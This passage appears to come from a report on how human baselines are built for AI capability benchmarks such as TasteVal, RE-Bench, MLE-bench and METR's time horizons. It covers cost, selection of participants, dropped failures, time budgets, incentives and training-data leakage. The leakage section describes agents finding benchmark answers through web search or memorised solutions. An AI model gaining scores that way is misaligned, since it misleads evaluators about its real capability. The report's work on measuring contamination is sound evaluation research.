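An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, so 24 attempts cost about $219,000. Most of this was pay. The median expert worked for 67 hours, which comes to nearly $8,000 at $119 an hour, while 40 hours on the chip cost $100. RE-Bench's 71 attempts add up to 568 hours of work, which would cost about $68,000 at the same hourly rate, not counting computers or writing the tasks.

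If the human score is an average, halving its standard error (the typical error due to chance) takes four times as many attempts. At TasteVal's prices, that would raise the bill from $219,000 to about $876,000. This expense is probably one reason evaluators so often settle for two or three people per task.

With a historical record, somebody else has already paid for the human work. MLE-bench uses the results of thousands of teams from 75 contests, whose organisers offered an average of about $26,000 in prizes, or nearly $2 million in all. None of that money came from the benchmark's budget. Having three experts attempt each contest, for 225 attempts in all, would cost another $2 million at TasteVal's average cost. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a record that covers many tasks and a trial that covers a few.

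Evaluators who use existing records still have to choose suitable tasks, then rebuild and check the scoring. PaperBench spent weeks on the marking scheme for each paper. TasteVal's eight tasks took about 240 hours to write, and the experts who attempted them worked for roughly 1,600 hours. Using a record saves the experts' time and sometimes much of the time spent writing tasks.

Testing another model adds little to a trial's cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about what an expert earns in two and a half hours, so its six attempts at each of seven tasks cost roughly $12,000 in total. If the tasks are public, other organisations can reuse the human results, as Google DeepMind did with RE-Bench's. TasteVal's tasks are private, so outside researchers need access from Jaffe and Sherburn to reuse its human results or recruit more experts to check them.

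## Who is counted: selection in records and in trials

Selection determines which people and which attempts count towards the human score. People decide whether to enter, organisers or evaluators decide which attempts to keep, and someone then chooses one figure, such as the median or the best, to represent everyone. When a trial has only two or three experts per task, its result depends heavily on who they are and which of their results the evaluators use. Historical records have the same problem, although they include far more people.

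### One AI and five human scores

Suppose many people enter a contest and their results follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Scores are in standard deviations (SD) from the entrants' mean, so about two thirds of entrants fall between −1 and +1. An AI scores +1.0 SD on the same problem, better than 84% of the entrants.

| Human score | SD from the entrants' mean | AI at +1.0 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Median entrant | 0 | ahead |
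| Expected best of 3 entrants | +0.85 | ahead |
| Start of the top 10% | +1.28 | behind |
| Expected best of 3 people from a stronger group | +1.85 | behind |
| Expected best of 1,000 entrants | +3.24 | far behind |

The expected best of three is the average top result over many random draws of three entrants. The expected best result rises with group size, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional, but it rises slowly. If scores are normally distributed, it is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The same AI could therefore do better than the best of three people and still fall far short of the human record, and an evaluator could truthfully report either result.

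The stronger group in the table has a mean 1 SD above the contest's, perhaps because the evaluators recruited only people with several years of research experience. If its results are as spread out as the contest's, its expected best of three is also 1 SD higher, at +1.85, and the AI loses. The expected best of 20 ordinary entrants is about the same, so changing who is eligible can matter more than recruiting several times as many people.

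These are averages, and a single trial can turn out differently. If the AI beats a share *F* of a group, the chance that it beats all *n* people drawn from that group is *F*^*n*. Against three ordinary entrants this is 0.84³, or about 60%, so the AI would lose to at least one of them in about two trials out of five. Against three people from the stronger group, where it is average, its chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Two teams running the same trial with different people could easily reach opposite conclusions.

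The best result is also less stable than the average. With three ordinary entrants, the average typically varies by about 0.58 SD from trial to trial, and the best result by about 0.75 SD. In one trial out of eight, all three people, including the "best human", score below the average for entrants in general.

### How real leaderboards differ

The example assumes a normal curve, one person per result, and entrants who all make a serious attempt without copying each other, and few leaderboards meet these conditions.

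Most people who sign up for a contest never appear on its leaderboard. *Public Kaggle Competition "IceCube – Neutrinos in Deep Ice"* (2023) reports that 6,460 people registered for a contest to analyse data from a neutrino detector at the South Pole, and 901 submitted a valid solution. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes another contest, in which 230 of 1,396 entrants submitted anything. If the others looked at the problem and decided they would do badly, the leaderboard overstates how well a typical interested person would have done. But many may have signed up out of curiosity and never opened the data.

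Some entrants who submit make little effort. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (2021) covers a contest to identify which laboratory had designed a piece of DNA. The top 10% of its 299 teams made an average of 49.1 submissions, and the bottom 10% made 1.4. In the Trojan horse contest, where teams had to reconstruct hidden triggers planted in forecasting models, only half the teams beat the trivial answer of an all-zero trigger. However, *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) reports that most teams in a chemistry contest were active throughout, though many submitted once or worked for only a day or two.

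Casual entrants raise an AI's percentile rank without changing its distance from the winner. Suppose the example's contest has 1,000 serious entrants, and another 1,000 people submit the organisers' sample file. The AI at +1.0 SD then beats 92% of the field instead of 84%. With the same predictions, it goes from no medal to bronze under Kaggle's thresholds. The median drops to about the level of the weakest serious entrant, while the record stays at +3.24.

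Entrants also copy one another. On Kaggle, people often publish notebooks (documents containing code and its results) while a contest is running. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 4,465 public notebooks from 134 contests. About 8% began as a direct copy of another notebook, and 24% had at least one version that was nearly identical to someone else's code. In a smaller sample of 430, only 3% were near-copies from start to finish, so most people who borrowed code went on to change it.

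Copying on leaderboards could be more common than this, because Yan and colleagues kept only notebooks with at least five versions saved over at least three days. That filter leaves out anyone who copied a solution, submitted it and left. They also could not see work done outside Kaggle or kept private. The people who publish are also unusual, since Kaggle Grandmasters wrote 9% of the histories.

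Because teams copy code, 1,000 results can contain far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts. If only 100 were independent, the expected best would be +2.51 instead of +3.24. But shared code also gives everyone a better starting point, so the median may rise even as the record becomes less impressive. In the Trojan horse contest, only 14 teams improved on one public notebook. An AI that narrowly beat that notebook would have come about 15th, and might have beaten many of the teams below it only because they hadn't run the notebook.

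Some results also come from teams. The 901 participants in the neutrino contest formed 812 teams, so most worked alone, but a team that averages its members' predictions can score better than any member could alone. If such a team wins, no individual has matched the winning score.

Finally, Kaggle's user base has changed. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, found that registered users rose from 4.2 million in March 2020 to 13.3 million in May 2023, and they suggest that many joined to learn new skills during the pandemic. Beating 90% of entrants could therefore have become easier, but the size of the effect is unclear because most users never enter a given contest, and only 100 of the 901 participants in the 2023 neutrino contest were new to Kaggle.

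### Missing failures

*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (2025) gives unusually complete figures on dropout. More than 170 teams registered, 66 took part and 24 finished. The teams that dropped out had typically done badly in the early stages.

If the 66 teams' results were normally distributed, about ten would score above +1.0 SD, and the AI from the example would rank 11th. If the 24 teams that finished were also the best 24, the AI would still rank 11th, but only just above the middle of the final ranking. A reader who saw only that ranking would mistake a strong result for an average one. The real effect was probably smaller, since some good teams may have dropped out for lack of time.

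Other records leave out failures more completely. Freelance payouts cover only finished jobs, and published papers mostly describe methods that worked. Evaluators who run an AI ten times know about all ten attempts, so they end up comparing its successes and failures with people's successes alone. This makes the AI's success rate look worse, relative to people's, than it is.

Evaluators may exclude failed attempts even in a recruited trial. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the human working times behind METR's time horizons. The researchers started with about 460 human attempts and kept 286 successful ones, dropping failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They then took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task.

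Suppose one person finishes a task in 2 hours, another takes 4, and a third gives up. The geometric mean of the two finishing times is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours. If the third person would have finished after 16 hours, the mean for all three would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or 5.0 hours. If only the successes are counted, an AI that can do the task gets credit for a 2.8-hour task instead of a 5-hour one.

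Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts because some failures reveal little about how hard a task is for an AI. Their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early on hard tasks and move on to ones where they expected to earn more. Other people seemed to lack the right expertise, or may have been bored or interrupted. But the team acknowledges that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter, and AI therefore less capable, especially on longer tasks, where people often failed more than half the time.

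They also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI models. It was about 1.5 hours, well below the eight hours one might expect given that baseliners could be paid for up to eight hours per task. The team considers this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. That is about three times the baseliners' measured horizon but well short of eight hours, so whether the model had passed "human level" depends on how one counts the people who gave up.

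The same note suggests, as a compromise, treating an attempt that failed after *X* hours as evidence that the task takes longer than *X*. This would lengthen the estimates, but it would still count a bored person quitting early as evidence about the task. Using the ordinary mean of the successful times would also have raised the estimates, by about 25% according to METR.

Dropping failures also changes who the human score describes. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's task lengths average the times of its top baseliners, and that the top baseliners probably differed from task to task. An AI that matched these times on every task would be more versatile than a typical baseliner.

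### Who takes part in a trial

Recruited trials can screen out casual entrants and record failed attempts, but they include only people the evaluators could reach who were willing and had time to take part. A typical TasteVal attempt took well over a week's working hours, which is hard to fit around a full-time research job. METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals but says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

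Knowledge of the particular project can matter even more than general skill. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer fixed one bug in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes to produce an equally good fix. The AI models' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. An AI that can do "an hour's work" by this measure can do what takes a capable newcomer an hour, but the same work might take the person it would replace only a few minutes.

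This kind of selection makes the human score too low as an estimate for an AI company's own staff. The same score might be too high for ordinary programmers, since most of METR's baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Records can also err in either direction, because the winner of a large contest sets an unusually high standard, while a median that includes casual entrants sets a low one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose any feature of their recruitment that probably biased the sample significantly, which would at least let readers judge the direction of the bias.

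With very few participants, the result can depend on which person's attempt is counted. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task. They had about four hours and could use Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant. The agent did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, but *AppSci-Bench* concludes that neither side was consistently ahead.

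The two findings are consistent, because an agent as good as each of the two people would still lose to the better of them on most tasks. If all three are equally good and their results differ only by chance, each is equally likely to come first. The agent would then lose to the better person on two thirds of the tasks and to both people on one third. For the same reason, a model that beats TasteVal's human score, which is the best human attempt on each task, has done more than match the average expert there.

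### Refusing to work without AI

Recruitment has become harder for trials in which people must work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that it no longer trusted the results of its experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, mainly because of who was taking part and which tasks they were submitting.

In METR's experiment, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do anyway. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI and compared the times. In the first round, from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The second round began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first round. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took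 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it believes the main reason for developers' reluctance was that they expected more from AI than before.

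Another participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. A few such tasks can account for most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, but if the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

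Randomisation makes the two sets of submitted tasks comparable, but it does not make them representative of the developer's work, because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before they are randomised. The comparison is also reliable only if developers finish the tasks they are assigned. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without it. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the remaining times make unaided work look faster than it was.

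METR's data cannot show how much larger the true effect was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) filled in the missing tasks and developers with values deliberately biased towards large benefits from AI, which raised the overall estimated speedup from about 6% to about 20%. METR says that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing people include the most active users of AI, who may be the most interesting ones.

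METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part, and fixed task assignments, which would stop participants from holding back tasks they dread. It is also considering having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce selection among tasks, but it would probably deter even more of the people who refuse to give up AI altogether.

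The experiment compared people with and without AI, but evaluators who want an unaided human baseline have to recruit from the same shrinking group of people willing to work without it. It isn't clear which way this biases the score. They may be better at working without AI than their colleagues because they have stayed in practice, but the people who refuse may include some of the strongest engineers. Allowing AI help, as *AppSci-Bench* did, makes recruitment easier, but then, as with Anthropic's take-home exam, the score no longer measures people alone.

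### When the best people are the right comparison

An evaluator might reply that selection is not a problem if the question is about the best people. Someone testing whether AI can find better methods than anyone has found so far should compare it with the record, not the hundreds of weaker entries. A company that wants to replace a team of elite researchers would also learn little from comparing AI with the median Kaggle entrant. On this view, the correct human score in the example is +3.24 SD, and the AI, at +1.0, is far below it.

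A record shows the best human performance only if it comes from people who were among the best and were trying hard. The best of 1,000 students may be worse than an average specialist. In the genetic engineering contest, 75 teams, a quarter of the field, beat every previously published machine-learning result on the problem. An evaluator looking for the best human result before the contest would have chosen a published score that the 75th-place team later beat.

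The evaluator also has to decide whether "the best people" means one person or whoever is best at each task. An AI that came fifth in every contest would never beat the best human result, but it might have a better overall record than any single competitor.

The remaining difficulty is luck, because the winner of a large contest is usually both skilled and lucky. Suppose that half of the variance in the example's results comes from lasting differences in skill and half from chance. A winner at +3.24 SD would then be expected to score only +1.62 in a second contest of the same kind against the same field. An AI that averaged +1.0 would still be behind, but by much less than on the first leaderboard. To estimate the skill of the best people, an evaluator therefore needs results from the same people on more than one occasion.

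## Time and effort behind each human score

The winner of a contest may be more skilled or luckier than the other entrants, or may have worked longer. Leaderboards don't record hours, so a team that worked every evening for two months and a student who spent one weekend each get a single line.

Without those hours, an evaluator can't choose a fair time budget for an AI. Suppose the winner of the hospital contest reached 80% accuracy, and an AI reaches 74% in 24 hours. If the winner worked for 30 hours, the AI did worse in roughly the same time. If the winner worked for 600 hours and had only 71% after the first 24, the AI was ahead at that point and might have stayed ahead. The leaderboard shows 80% in both cases. Who wins can depend on the time budget. In RE-Bench, for example, the 2024 agents beat the experts with two hours and lost to them with 32.

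### Months for people and a day for agents

A Kaggle team's submission dates show when it was active during the weeks or months of a contest, but the team may have worked hard throughout a ten-day gap between submissions or not at all.

With up to five scored submissions a day, a team can also try two ideas and keep the better one. MLE-bench's agents get 24 hours and no scores while they work. They can hold back some of the training data and test their models on it, but careful human teams do the same.

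Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues gave the agents of 2024 more time. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, or about two more medals across the 75 contests, when it had 100 hours per contest instead of 24 and up to 5,000 candidate solutions instead of 500. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly. The total sometimes fell from one hour to the next because AIDE, the program running the model, didn't always pick its best solution.

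Extra attempts made a bigger difference. o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of contests with one attempt at each and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts, or 144 hours in all, to reach 17.0%. Separate attempts look like a much better use of time than one long run, but part of the advantage comes from counting only the best attempt. An agent working alone couldn't reliably identify its best attempt without the private scores.

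If o1-preview had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every contest, eight independent attempts would win at least one medal 1 − (1 − 0.169)⁸ = 77% of the time. The actual figure was 34.1%, which means that the model kept winning medals in the same contests and rarely won any in the rest. Even with two months of repeated attempts, it would probably not have matched a good team that worked for two months.

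Newer agents benefit more from long runs. Fable 5 doubled its progress on the NanoGPT Speedrun between the end of its first day and its ninth day. A 24-hour limit therefore probably holds back the agents of late 2026 more than it held back GPT-4o, and comparing agents with people who had months becomes less fair to the AI as agents improve.

### Which hours to count

Evaluators who recruit people can log the hours they work, but have to decide which hours to count. PaperBench's 48 hours included time when experiments ran unattended, while TasteVal's main clock counted only the time when the chip was busy.

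METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8/4.4).

That figure measures how much human attention the newer model saves. The saving in days or dollars could differ, because an agent can keep working while its user sleeps. Active time has also become harder to assign to a single task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

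An hour of AI time isn't equivalent to an hour of human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An evaluator can match the two by giving each eight hours or the same amount of money, but either way needs to know how long the people worked.

### From working hours to a time horizon

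METR's time horizons instead use human hours to measure how hard a task is, and the AI doesn't have to finish in the same time.

Kwa and colleagues built the original measure on more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer software tasks, contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. A task's length was the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. For example, picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes 3 seconds, and converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes.

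The researchers had no usable human time for 21 of the 169 tasks, so they estimated those times from how long similar tasks had taken and how long their own testers had needed under looser conditions. At least one person had completed each task, which showed that the task was possible but not how long a typical contractor would need.

RE-Bench tasks have no finishing point. For example, a participant can always try to make a training script a little faster. Kwa and colleagues therefore used a different rule for these tasks. They set each task's length at eight hours and counted an AI as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

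Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1 would succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the usual 50% horizon.

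A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for four hours, and it doesn't carry over to every kind of work. In its January note on limitations, METR reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software. METR also mentions an unexplained result from SWE-Lancer, where models' success didn't correlate with a job's price, although price should roughly track the hours involved.

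The tasks also have to be single pieces of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share them out. Similarly, a two-month Kaggle contest isn't necessarily a two-month task. If a team spent most of that time testing ideas that didn't depend on each other, a larger team could have tested them in a week.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

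One possible reason is that people spend much of a short task getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Someone who took 12 minutes to finish a task may have spent only 3 of them programming.

### What failed attempts and estimates change

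METR's method treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons without that assumption, allowing for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and times that METR had estimated.

Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a published horizon of 5 hours would become about 6.4 to 7.4 hours. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, and a 5-hour horizon could be anywhere from 2.2 to 11.5 hours.

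Yet the doubling time, the time it takes the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because the chance of success in the formula depends only on the ratio *t*/*h*. If every task really takes 40% longer than METR thought, every model's horizon also rises by 40%, which raises the whole trend without changing its slope.

The slope changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the best horizon goes from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years, which is four doublings, or one every six months. If the one-hour tasks are timed correctly but the 16-hour tasks actually take 32 hours, there were five doublings, or one every 4.8 months.

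Something similar may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who already had a few hours' familiarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on this set doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. For the easiest problems, the annotators' estimates were lower than the times METR's contractors took. This makes the earlier, weaker models look worse than they were, and the growth since then look faster.

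This problem has less effect on the long-run trend for METR's own tasks. Their lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at the long end would change the trend only slightly. But METR acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If the estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, when the best models were succeeding on more of those tasks.

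ErnestScribbler points to a related bias that the reanalysis could not test. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the measured human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this, which would show which baseliners attempted which tasks.

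### Tasks too long to time

By early 2026, models were reaching task lengths for which METR had the fewest human timings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because there are few very long tasks and partly because the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

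Timing people on longer tasks would be very expensive. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal uses for its experts, three people working for a month on one task would cost nearly $60,000. If half of all attempts failed, timing three successful attempts would take about six people and cost about $119,000. A suite of 50 such tasks would cost about $6 million. Skilled people would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

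METR added longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. The human times for these tasks are therefore forecasts. One way to test them would be to have the same estimators predict how long shorter tasks take, using tasks on which people have already been timed. But estimators who are good at predicting a day's work could still be bad at predicting a month's, when more can go wrong.

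Other tasks in the update are scored on the quality of the result, so they don't need an estimate in hours. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. The researchers did not find any of them useful, but the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, were rated "borderline above the bar", while the best models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

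Judging quality avoids having to time anyone, but it loses the main advantage of a time horizon, which is that it puts very different tasks on one scale. If a model designs a useful evaluation, judging the evaluation's quality doesn't show whether the model replaced a day or a month of a researcher's work.

Even with perfect timing, a time horizon would be hard to interpret for the longest tasks. People usually work with others on projects that last for months, but all of METR's original tasks were self-contained. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. It writes that the question has no right answer, because its tasks involved no exchanges with a person.

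### Prizes, reputation and pay

People can produce very different work in the same number of hours, depending on their motivation. Prize money alone can't explain the effort behind most Kaggle scores. The competitions in MLE-bench have an average prize of about $26,000. In a contest with 1,000 teams, that averages $26 per team, or about 26 cents an hour for a team that worked 100 hours. People also enter to learn, to earn Kaggle's medals and titles, and to impress employers. Researchers who spend months trying to get a result for a paper have similar reasons, since a good publication can lead to a job.

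These rewards go mainly to the people who do best. A team in 20th place with a month left has a strong incentive to keep working, while a team in 700th place has little. The best scores on a leaderboard therefore probably took the most work, and they overstate what the same people could do in a day.

A baseliner on an hourly rate earns the same for a mediocre result as for an excellent one, unless the evaluators add a bonus. METR's bonus for speed made sense for measuring how long tasks take, but it gave people a reason not to check their work. A fixed time limit also discourages ambitious ideas. Someone who spends six of their eight hours on an approach that fails has only two left to try another, whereas a contest entrant can start again the following week.

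A fixed time limit makes results easier to compare because everyone stops at the same point. It also helps keep skilled participants who would have dropped out of an unpaid contest after a bad first evening.

Motivation also affects comparisons of human and AI reliability. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining an AI's horizon by the longest tasks on which it succeeds more often than METR's baseliners do, instead of by the 50% threshold. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, which suggested that AI would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. Under the usual measure, they doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

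Much of that difference in speed can come from the slopes of the AI and human success curves, because the new measure is the point where the two curves cross. Suppose the slope *β* is 1 for the AI and 0.6 for people, so human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Each time the AI's ordinary horizon doubles, the crossing point increases by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − 0.6)), or about 5.7. This factor is larger when the two slopes are closer.

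The crossing point also depends on how often people gave up, and METR's payment scheme encouraged them to give up on hard tasks. With a stronger incentive to persist, they would have succeeded more often, and the AI would have overtaken them later.

### Research ideas from recruits

Evaluators rarely ask whether recruits' work is as good as their usual work, but Si, Yang and Hashimoto did in their study of research ideas. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write a proposal, and the five best proposals earned another $1,000 each. The researchers spent a median of about five hours on their proposals, and 37 of them came up with the idea on the spot. On average, they ranked their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

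If the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a normal curve, an idea at that rank is only 0.18 standard deviations above the researcher's average, while the expected value for the best of ten ideas is 1.54 above. Researchers normally drop many ideas before they spend months on one, so the ideas behind their papers are probably much closer to 1.54.

Other researchers, who didn't know which proposals came from an AI, judged the AI's ideas to be more novel than the human ones. But the AI's ideas had gone through much tougher selection. The system generated thousands of candidates on each topic and ranked them, so its top-ranked ideas were being compared with whatever an expert had thought of that week.

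The self-rankings could be wrong. Some people may have been modest, or may have wanted an excuse in case reviewers disliked their proposal. But they also had a good reason to hold back their best ideas, since $300 is little compensation for giving away an idea they could use in their next paper.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out the ideas, randomly assigning each expert one written by either a person or an AI. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. After the projects were done, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

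The first study therefore seems to have underestimated people, because the recruits had not offered their best ideas and reviewers who read only the proposals missed some strengths of the ideas the recruits did offer. The study found that AI produced more appealing proposals than experts write in about five hours. A reader of that study alone could have wrongly concluded that AI had overtaken experts at finding research ideas.

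The experts in the follow-up were also carrying out someone else's idea. Ideas were assigned at random, so this should have affected human and AI ideas about equally, which makes the comparison between them fair. The finished projects may still be weaker than ones these researchers would have chosen themselves and pursued for a year. Evaluators could get closer to that standard by paying people for research they already plan to do, as METR did with software developers, but researchers might then withhold the projects they most want to publish.

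## Leakage into training data and changed conditions

An AI that attempts a 2019 Kaggle contest in 2026 may have been trained many times on the winning solution, which did not exist when the human entrants started. *AgentGA* (2026) lists material about public Kaggle contests that models might have seen in training, including task descriptions, advice on preparing the data and complete solutions.

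### How the answers reach an AI

The most direct form of leakage is a model memorising the correct answers to the test cases. Kaggle often keeps these answers private even after a contest ends. When it did, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, who created MLE-bench, had to build a new test set from the public training data. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that anyone could already download the answers to these new test sets. In early experiments, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-4 the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic contest and found that it could continue for several more. For MLE-bench, they looked for datasets that were not popular outside Kaggle and forbade agents to write predictions from memory.

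A model can also memorise a solution, such as the code of a gold-medal team, and reproduce it. Memorisation is harder to detect when the model retains only the winning strategy. Suppose the winners of the hospital contest made most of their progress by counting each patient's earlier emergency visits. A model that has learned this from its training data can write entirely new code and still skip the three weeks of failed experiments that led the winners to the idea.

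An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this contamination. At the mildest level, search results reveal only the benchmark's name or the question number. At the next, a page gives context that narrows down the answer, and at the worst, a page contains both the question and the answer.

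Some Kaggle agents search for winning solutions to similar problems. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these searches can turn up write-ups of the contest the agent is attempting. Blocking the contest's name isn't enough, because contests come in series. One gold-medal notebook from the second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest on Kaggle reuses code from the winner of the first, so an agent tested on the first contest could find part of its winning solution under the second contest's name.

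The best medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. The benchmark's leaderboard has since paused new submissions, partly because of concerns about where agents get their knowledge. Models improved greatly over that period, so most of the rise may be genuine, but the medal rates alone can't show how much of it is.

### Why only one side gains

Leakage does not change the human score in a historical record, because the people finished before there was anything to leak. In the hospital contest, if recalling a trick from its training data raised the AI's accuracy from 70% to 76%, its normalised score against the winner would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

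A few leaked tasks can noticeably change an average. Suppose an AI would win medals in 20% of MLE-bench's 75 contests without leakage, but has memorised good solutions to 15 of them and wins medals in 90% of those. Its overall rate is then (0.9 × 15 + 0.2 × 60) / 75, or 34%. That would look like a broad improvement, although the AI's rate on the other 60 contests is still 20%.

People recruited for a trial, like models, may have already seen a public task, but an evaluator can ask them and replace anyone who has. Asking a model whether it has seen the task is much less reliable, and outside evaluators usually can't inspect its training data.

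A model can learn useful methods from old contests without leakage, just as good human competitors learn from past winners. Jin and colleagues tested how much this kind of knowledge helps an AI. They sorted 160 contests into 12 subject areas and held back one from each as a test. Another AI agent then wrote advice based on the winning solutions to the other 148, none of which could have drawn on the 12 test contests. The advice raised the tested agent's normalised score by 123.9%. Scores improved on all 12 contests, and 11 of the improvements were statistically significant. On a contest about forecasting energy use, every attempt with the advice beat the best attempt without it, although none of the related contests involved energy.

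An AI can therefore gain a lot from reading about Kaggle, even if it hasn't seen the contest it is tested on. This knowledge is real expertise, and an evaluator who wants to know what the AI can do today should count it. But people who entered Kaggle's early contests had far fewer write-ups to learn from, which complicates comparing the AI with them.

### MLE-bench's checks in 2024

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues checked for leakage in three ways, all with models from 2024. In one, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest. A language model assigns a probability to each next token of a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it has trained on. They averaged the probabilities over the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, many of them by winners. GPT-4o did no better on the contests with the highest averages.

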